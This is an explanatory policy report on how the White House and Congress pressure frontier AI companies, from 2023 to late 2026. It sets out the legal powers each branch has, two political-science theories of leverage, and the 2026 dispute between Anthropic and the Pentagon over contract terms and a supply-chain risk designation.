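# White House and congressional pressure on AI companies, and which one frontier developers respond to

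## Who puts pressure on AI companies in Washington, and what counts as a response?

Two elected branches of the United States government try to influence the companies that build artificial intelligence. The executive branch, made up of the president, the White House staff and the federal departments and agencies, buys AI services, licenses exports, opens investigations and asks for favours. Congress (the House of Representatives and the Senate) writes laws, sets spending and questions executives in public. Since 2023, both branches have paid growing attention to frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these companies have changed course after a demand from Washington, and some have not. It is much harder to establish that the demand caused the change, or that one branch caused it rather than the other.

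### The actors and what they want

Within the executive branch, the White House sets the direction, and in October 2026 it created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. The Pentagon matters mostly as a customer. The Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office that tests models. The Justice Department can sue companies or join lawsuits on their side. In Congress, the majority party in each chamber chairs the committees, so the party that wins a chamber gets most of its power to investigate.

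The frontier developers that come up most often are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Microsoft also comes up, both as a developer and as a seller of computing power. They all want some mix of federal contracts, advanced chips, electricity, building permits for data centres, and rules stable enough to plan around.

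The mix of pressures differs by company. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testified in court that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google designs its own AI chips and sells cloud services to agencies, which probably makes it less worried about chip supply and more exposed as a contractor. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has little federal revenue to lose, so rules should matter more to it than procurement (government buying and the conditions attached to it). xAI sued to overturn Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department intervened in the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

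In its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company fears "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its safety positions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also lists the Pentagon among its risk factors, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Some of this is boilerplate, since companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn about policy changes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt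 Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). But Anthropic's computing commitments are large, at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. To meet them, it needs years of access to chips, power and permits, all of which Washington can influence.

### Who has held power since 2023

| Period | President | House | Senate |
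|---|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican, 222–213 | Democratic, 51–49 |
| January 3 to January 20, 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican, 220–215 | Republican, 53–47 |
| January 20, 2025 to January 3, 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Republican, 220–215 | Republican, 53–47 |
| From January 3, 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Democratic, at least 260 seats | Democratic, 56–44 |

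These are the margins at election, before deaths and resignations. The Senate figures count independents with the party they sit with. In 2023, the U.S. Senate's list gives Democrats only 47 seats, and four independents supplied the rest of the majority. The House that convened in January 2025 had the smallest majority in modern history by number of seats, according to Pew Research Center's *Slim majorities have become more common in the U.S. House and Senate*. The next House will have the largest majority in more than 30 years, with 260 Democratic seats as of December 4, 2026, and two races still open, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats took nine Republican seats, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, according to Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026).

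The table also shows why it is hard to compare the branches between January 2025 and December 2026. One party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so a company that pleased the president seldom had to defy the congressional majority, and compliance with one branch could look like compliance with both. The president and Congress did not always agree, however. According to the consultancy ML Strategies (2026), the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99–1 in 2025, and Trump pursued the same end by executive order that December.

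From January 2027, AI companies will face pressure from a Republican White House and a new Democratic majority in the House. A new majority can issue subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for testimony or documents), hold high-profile hearings and take closed-door testimony, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). It is less clear what Democrats will ask for. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter described the tech industry as aligning with the White House, and Democrats as torn between a populist attack on tech billionaires and a friendlier line on innovation. When Hakeem Jeffries, now in line to be Speaker, set up a Democratic commission on AI policy, advocacy groups complained that its leaders were too close to the industry.

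### How policy turned, and turned again

Section 4.2 of Biden's main AI order, issued on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm (Federal Register, 2023). An interim threshold applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The section required developers to report but gave no official the power to stop a release.

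Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American "AI dominance". A deregulatory year followed. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from the name of its testing office. Then, in spring 2026, Anthropic built a model called Mythos that was good enough at finding security flaws to alarm officials, and the White House began planning to examine new models before their release. This led to the White House's *Executive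 Order 14409* (2026), signed on June 2, which set up a voluntary scheme for early government access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from a largely hands-off approach, but the White House denied that it was conducting AI model oversight, in a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, another law firm.

### Five ways a company can react

A company under pressure has more choices than giving in or fighting. Five reactions cover nearly everything that has happened since 2023.

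- Obeying an order. The demand is legally binding and the company does what it requires. A developer that sent Commerce its red-team results under Biden's order would have been doing this.
- Granting a request. Officials ask, the law does not compel, and the company agrees. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.
- Anticipatory compliance. The company changes something before anyone demands it, in the hope that nobody will. King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here*, written before the midterms, reports that some companies were already preparing for investigations that Democrats had yet to open.
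- Refusal. The company says no and accepts the consequences. Anthropic did so when the Pentagon wanted its contract to permit "all lawful use" of its models.
- Not answering. The company lets a letter lie, or sends back a reply that skips the question. This is cheap when the sender is in the minority and has no subpoena to follow up with.

These categories can overlap in practice. In Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, sources at top AI companies said they were cooperating with the White House's plans for reviewing models, partly "to avoid more draconian steps". Officials had already asked, so the cooperation counts as granting a request, but the companies had the same motive as in anticipatory compliance, which was to accept a smaller burden to avoid a larger one. It is safest to classify a reaction by what officials had demanded at the time and to treat the motive as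 a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### Three tests, and an invented launch

A reaction is anything a company does when a demand is current or expected. It counts as a *response to pressure* only if the demand made a difference to what the company did. Three things help show whether it did: when the company acted, what it gave up by acting, and whether the company itself says the demand was the reason.

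A hypothetical developer, Tamarack, has announced that it will release a new model on June 1. On May 18, a White House official calls and asks for 30 days to test it. On May 27, Tamarack moves the launch to July 1. A newspaper learns of the call and reports that the White House delayed the model.

The timing fits rather well, since the delay was as long as the one requested. An eleven-day delay would have been weaker evidence. But if an internal schedule dated May 12 showed the launch already moved to July, the call could not have caused the delay. Without such a document, an investigator has to ask what else happened in those nine days. If a rival released a better model on May 24, or Tamarack's own engineers found a serious fault, the dates would fit those explanations just as well.

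The cost of the delay is also evidence of whether Tamarack was under pressure. If customers had signed contracts for June and Tamarack had to compensate them, it had a strong reason to delay, because companies do not give up a month's revenue without one. That reason was not necessarily outside pressure, since a dangerous fault in the model would also justify an expensive delay. If Tamarack lacked the servers to run the model before July anyway, the delay cost it nothing, and granting the request was an easy way to please a useful official. Tamarack could still have been under pressure in that case, but the delay would not be evidence of it.

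It is also hard to judge how much a company gives up by complying, because companies influence what officials ask of them. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on May 21, but postponed it after calls that reportedly came from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other tech leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Pillsbury also wrote that the order was reportedly edited to meet industry concerns. A company that joins a scheme after its own industry has softened it gives up less than it appears to.

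Finally, a statement from Tamarack that "we delayed at the government's request" would be good evidence but not proof, because the company may want to blame a late product on Washington or look patriotic before a contract award. It may also have reasons to deny government influence, such as not wanting customers to think that officials control its release calendar. Statements are stronger evidence when lying is punishable, as in sworn testimony or a securities filing, and when they embarrass the speaker. Even then, the wording matters. Anthropic's prospectus is a legal document, but its warnings are about what the government *might* do to the business. They are evidence that the company takes Washington seriously as a risk, but not that it changed any particular decision.

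The case would be harder to interpret if a senator had also written to Tamarack on May 20, asking it to publish its safety tests before launch. Both demands would then precede the same delay, so timing alone couldn't show which one the company responded to, but its use of the extra month could. If Tamarack gave the model to government testers and published nothing, it did what the White House asked and not what the senator asked. If it published the tests and gave no testers access, the senator's letter is the more likely explanation. If it did both, the case is little evidence of which branch mattered more.

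### Why the visible cases mislead

All of this assumes that the pressure became public, but a threat made by telephone often stays private. If it works, the company adjusts, the official moves on, and neither has much reason to talk about it. Failed threats are easier to find because they tend to end in a lawsuit, a public attack or a cancelled contract, all of which make news.

Public cases can greatly overstate how often AI companies resist pressure. Suppose officials pressure ten companies in a year, eight quietly comply, and two refuse and end up in court. If the public learns only about the two court cases, it will look as though AI companies always resist, when only one in five did. Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon is well documented largely because Anthropic refused. If a supplier had accepted the same clause without argument, there would be little record of it beyond the signed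 contract.

Secrecy also hides some failures, because an official may ask a company for something, be refused, and drop the matter. Successes become visible when both parties want the credit, so signing ceremonies are a poor sample of cooperation.

The public record has different gaps for Congress and the executive branch. Members of Congress usually want an audience and publish their letters, so outsiders can check whether a company answered. *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises companies on investigations, describes publicity as one of Congress's tools against a company that will not cooperate. The executive branch can apply pressure privately by telephone, in contract talks, or through an "is-informed letter", a non-public notice from the Commerce Department that one company needs an export licence for a named product. The public record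 therefore probably includes most of what Congress asked for, including the many requests that went nowhere, but a smaller share of what the White House and its agencies asked for, weighted toward requests that led to disputes.

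## What can the president and Congress each do to an AI company?

The president can change an AI company's situation within a day if an existing law gives one of his officials the power to act. Congress can create such powers or take them away, but it needs majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Much of the executive's pressure on AI companies therefore relies on laws that Congress passed for other purposes, such as keeping saboteurs out of military computers or supplying the army during the Korean War.

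### Why an executive order does not bind a company

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. The president can use one to have the Commerce Department write a rule or the Pentagon change its contracts, but it puts no legal duty on a private company unless a statute lets the president impose one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because no statute authorised it. Biden's 2023 order could require reports from AI developers because it drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

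An instruction to agencies can still hurt a company. When Trump used a social media post to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, several cut off access the same day, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They did so without government-wide instructions to implement the post, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

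To bind a whole industry, an agency normally has to write a regulation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that the agency publishes a draft, invites public comments and considers them before it issues the final rule. This can easily take a year, and the agency must already have authority from Congress. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that agencies could not license AI models without a new statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance.

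### Contracts and supply-chain exclusions

Like any large customer, the government can decide what it buys and on what terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order did not require a vote. Such a clause takes effect when a company signs or renews. Both sides usually have to agree to change an existing contract for a commercial product, but the agency can also end the contract "for convenience", which means it pays for the work done so far and does not have to show that the supplier did anything wrong. Bidders can protest the terms of a tender, though courts give agencies wide latitude to decide what they need.

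Exclusion from the supply chain is harsher, because it also cuts off a company's work through other contractors. Section 3252 of Title 10, a military statute from 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary may do so only to address the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The California district court pointed out that the section does not let the secretary bar a company from other agencies, or forbid defence contractors to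 deal with it on unrelated work.

The head of any agency can exclude a company as a supply chain risk under section 4713 of Title 41, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, which Congress added in a 2018 supply-chain law. The agency head must first get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, unless there is an urgent national security interest. The company has 60 days after receiving notice to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the exclusion, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

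The same 2018 law allows exclusion orders that can cover contractors across the government. An interagency council must assess the risk, consider milder alternatives and notify the supplier before recommending one, according to Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Contractors may still use the product in their commercial work.

Courts can undo an exclusion, but it takes time. Section 3252, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, bars judicial review when the secretary also uses a separate power in the section to limit what the government discloses. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* describes the section as barring review, but the California court reviewed Anthropic's designation under it and struck the designation down in August 2026. The D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation under section 4713 a month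 later. It had refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, and Anthropic waited from March 9 to September 25 for a ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has since asked for a rehearing.

### Export controls and private letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so a company may need a licence to share it with some of its own engineers. Commerce usually publishes its controls as rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect on receipt.

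Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American chip and equipment makers from supplying particular Chinese customers, and the letters often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Competitors, customers and most of Congress may learn of a letter only if the recipient discloses it.

In June 2026 Commerce sent a letter requiring licences for Anthropic's newest models. Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that allows individual notices when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

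Both grounds look open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had controlled model weights before but had never claimed control over a whole model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The letter also covered all foreign persons worldwide, although the regulation concerns particular countries. In the government's favour, Mayer Brown thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

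These doubts are hard to raise in court. The 2018 act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue agencies, so a challenger must argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on the first ground before the end of June. A company that receives a letter may well prefer to negotiate, since Commerce can narrow or withdraw the letter as quickly as it sent it.

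### The Defense Production Act, the FTC and favours

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. In February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the act to obtain its models without usage restrictions.

It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act can force a developer to supply a model without its usage limits. Commerce's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale, or for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained to drop its limits is a different product. The government could answer that it is buying the same software as everyone else, and that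 Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, works more slowly. Section 6(b) of its founding act lets it order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to study AI investments and partnerships. It can also demand documents when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices, and ask a court to enforce the demand. An inquiry can last for years, and a company has to pay legal fees and spend management time on it even if the FTC never brings a case. Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025, which makes the commission easier for a White House to steer.

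Officials can also pressure a company by granting or withholding favours. A new data centre may need federal permits for land, water or emissions, and a company that wants to install advanced chips in the Gulf states needs an export licence. Officials can speed up or delay these applications. An applicant can sue over an unreasonably delayed permit, but may lose the site or the customer before the court rules. The exemption for export decisions makes it harder to sue over chip licences. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a licence is late because the office is short of staff or because somebody in the White House dislikes the applicant.

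### Statutes, money and questions from Congress

Congress could set up a licensing system for AI models, ban a product outright, or repeal any of the powers above, none of which an official can do alone. Both chambers must pass the same text, and most bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes, according to *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell, 1999). If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even the large Democratic majorities of January 2027 can't override a veto alone.

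Congress can pass a law that names a particular company. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which punish a named party without a trial, but courts have accepted laws that name a company in order to prevent a danger. In 2017 Congress banned federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But Congress depends on the executive branch to enforce even a law this direct. Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law, and the app kept running.

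Congress has more control over money. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates, and one sentence in a spending bill can forbid them to use funds for a given purpose. The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, sets policy for the Pentagon. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach proposals that would fail on their own, as they did with the Kaspersky ban. Either kind of bill could set the terms on which the Pentagon buys AI. Those terms would affect the developer through the Pentagon, its customer, and often not until the next budget year.

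Letters and hearings carry much less legal force. Any member of Congress can write to a company, which has no legal duty to reply. A committee can invite an executive to testify, and the executive can decline, at the risk of bad publicity and perhaps a subpoena. But if a company answers a committee's investigation, a deliberate lie can be a crime, even without an oath.

Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. The minority normally cannot issue one by itself. If a company defies a subpoena, the full chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the matter to federal prosecutors. So from January 2027, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a company that defied a Democratic committee.

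Companies normally cannot sue to block a congressional subpoena, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work. A company that thinks a demand is improper may have to refuse it and risk contempt before a judge will hear its objections.

### The powers side by side

| Power | Speed | Votes needed | Secrecy | Reversibility | Court review |
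|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | At signing or renewal; termination can take days | None | Often partly private | Easy, by amendment or in the next contract | Limited: tender protests, contract claims, retaliation suits |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Immediate, once officials complete the required steps | None | The company gets notice; reasons may stay secret | The agency can withdraw it | Yes, but it can take months |
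| Is-informed letter | On receipt | None | Private unless the company discloses it | Commerce can withdraw it at once | Narrow |
| Defense Production Act order | Days to weeks | None, though Congress must renew most of the act periodically | Can stay private | Easy | Yes |
| FTC inquiry | Months to years | A majority of commissioners for major steps | Mostly confidential at first | The FTC can close it at any time | If the company resists a demand or contests an order |
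| Permits and chip licences | Weeks to years | None | Mostly private until a decision | Easy before approval, harder after construction starts | Ordinary for permits, narrow for chip licences |
| Statute | Months to years | House majority, usually 60 senators; two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto | Public | Hard, since it takes another statute | Yes |
| Spending or defence bill | Roughly once a year | As for a statute | Mostly public, with some classified parts | Spending limits usually lapse after a year; defence policy can be permanent | Yes, but rare |
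| Hearing | Weeks | None; the chair decides | Usually public | Publicity is hard to undo | Almost none |
| Letter | A day | None; one member is enough | Usually public | The member can drop the matter | Almost none |
| Subpoena | Weeks; enforcement can take years | The chair or a committee majority | Can stay private | The committee can withdraw it | Usually only after a refusal |

The executive branch's fastest powers are also easy to reverse, which makes them useful for bargaining. The Commerce Department can impose a restriction by letter and relax it a week later in return for a concession. A committee chair who offers a statute in return for a concession is promising something that needs hundreds of other members' votes.

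### When pressure on speech becomes unlawful

The First Amendment also limits how officials can use any of these powers against speech. They may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not force it to suppress its own speech or anyone else's. A lot of jawboning (official pressure by request, criticism or threat, without a formal order) falls between persuasion and force.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. But its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the list. He stopped selling the books. The Court held that this was censorship in practice, although no official had issued a formal order.

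In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if true, this was unconstitutional coercion. It considered Vullo's choice of words and tone, her power over the insurer, whether the insurer took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

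In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that Biden officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. It held, six to three, that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they could not show that a particular official's demand had caused a particular platform to remove their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate, and had tightened some of their rules before the officials intervened. The same problem of causation makes it hard to interpret how companies react to Washington.

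How much the First Amendment protects AI developers from government pressure depends heavily on what officials ask for. A request to test a model for hacking ability has little to do with anyone's opinions, while a demand that a chatbot stop criticising the president would be close to *Bantam Books*. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people produce with it, but not the weights.

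Contract disputes are harder to classify. The government may not cancel a contract to punish a supplier's views on public affairs, although courts give some weight to its needs as a buyer. Two courts applied the First Amendment to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and disagreed about the government's motive. The California district court cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that contract negotiations involve no protected speech, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured AI regulation.

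Members of Congress have more legal room to pressure companies, partly because each has little power alone. In 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon criticizing it for promoting a book that she said spread COVID-19 misinformation, and the book's authors sued her. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that her letter was probably lawful persuasion, in part because a single senator had no authority to punish Amazon. A similar letter from an official who decides on Amazon's licences would be much easier to challenge.

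### Two theories of who has leverage

Moe and Howell, two political scientists, argue that presidents gain power by moving first. The Constitution leaves the limits of executive power vague, and because the president runs the agencies, he can act quickly and without notice where those limits are unclear. Congress then has to respond to something that has already happened. Its members would all benefit from a stronger Congress, but each gains more from serving voters at home, so they judge a president's action by what it does for their districts. A bill to reverse the action can also die in committee, on the floor or by veto, and the president needs to stop it at only one of those points.

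Their model places policies on a line. Suppose that 0 means no federal control over AI releases and 100 means full control. The policy today is 10, the middle member of Congress wants 30 and the president wants 80. Exactly a third of Congress, just enough to sustain a veto, wants 50 or more. If only Congress can make policy, it passes 30, and the president signs because 30 is closer to his goal than 10. If he can act alone, he sets the policy at 50. Most members would like to go back to 30, but he can veto that, and the members at 50 and above will support him. He should not go straight to 80, because the member at 50 would rather have 30 than 80 and would help to override him. Acting alone gets him a policy 20 points closer to his goal than the one Congress would pass.

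The theory predicts that AI companies will watch the executive first and that Congress will seldom protect them from it. It also predicts that presidents will be boldest in foreign and security policy, where their actions hurt fewer voters at home, and the use of export controls and Pentagon contracts fits this. Presidents will be weaker when a plan needs new money, as a large testing agency would, because they then need Congress to act, not just to leave them alone. Moe and Howell expect courts to side with presidents most of the time, but consider courts a bigger threat to presidential power than Congress is.

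Moe and Howell's article proposes a theory but does not test it. Reeves (2018) reports in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* that presidents are more likely to issue executive orders when Congress and the courts are less likely to oppose them. On that evidence, Trump might issue fewer orders on AI once Democrats control Congress. Companies would not necessarily feel less pressure, though, because it can also come through phone calls, contract talks and is-informed letters, which a count of executive orders leaves out.

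If the legal scholar Halfteck is right in *Legislative Threats* (2006), Congress has more leverage over companies than the number of laws it passes suggests. A legislator threatens to regulate an industry unless it changes its behaviour, and implicitly promises to drop the bill if it does. The threat may be explicit or implied, or companies may anticipate it. Halfteck examined ten cases from different areas of law and used game theory to work out when threats are credible. They are more credible when legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or are visibly angry enough to do so.

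In a simple version of the calculation, a company should comply if the reduction in the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by what the bill would cost the company, exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose a bill would cost Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, $400 million and has a 25 percent chance of passing. If Tamarack can cut that chance to 10 percent by publishing its safety tests at a cost of $30 million, it should publish, because the bill's expected cost would fall by $60 million. If the bill had only a 5 percent chance to begin with, Tamarack should not publish, because even eliminating that chance would save an expected $20 million.

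If one developer's good behaviour persuades Congress to drop a bill, its competitors benefit too, so each developer would prefer that the others comply. But a handful of frontier developers can probably coordinate better than thousands of companies could, which should make them easier to threaten as a group.

Halfteck thinks that legislative threats are dangerous for democracy, because they let a legislator change an industry's conduct without a majority, a presidential signature or a judge's review. But companies can judge whether a threatened bill is likely to become law. A threat from a House committee in 2027 should have little effect if they expect Trump to veto the bill, and more if its sponsors can attach it to a defence bill that he wants to sign.

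The two theories predict different timing. If Moe and Howell are right, developers should change course soon after the executive acts or signals that it will. If legislative threats matter more, developers should make more voluntary promises when a bill gains support and weaken them after it dies. Some cases will fit both theories, as when a developer joins a voluntary White House scheme while a stricter bill is moving through Congress. To tell which pressure mattered, an investigator would need to know whether the company would still have joined if the bill had failed.

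## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Within a week, President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

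### The contract and the two exclusions

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the August 2026 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company to bring AI into more of the department's work.

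The military's terms were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They let it use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision. According to the order, these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

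In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions, which the later dispute was about.

Anthropic had a separate reason for each exclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also thought AI made surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If so, a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

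### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every agency and the Pentagon's contractors. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude.

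The two threats are hard to reconcile. A department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but a department that really feared sabotage would have little reason to force that supplier to keep working for it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted that every agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated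 work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to it. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". In the following week, the Treasury dropped Claude, and the agency that oversees nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

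The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

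### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier may not set military policy, because elected officials and the commanders under them, not a software company, answer for how the country fights. A contract that forbids something the law allows gives the company a say in operations, which Michael's memo called an "operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the exclusions. The Pentagon might not have time to do that during an attack.

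Michael also gave reasons to doubt how Anthropic would behave. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive talking to a Pentagon software contractor had questioned the use of Claude. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael treated the question as a sign that the company might object in future. At the D.C. Circuit, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, described a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She also said that the Pentagon had to act too quickly to try a milder measure.

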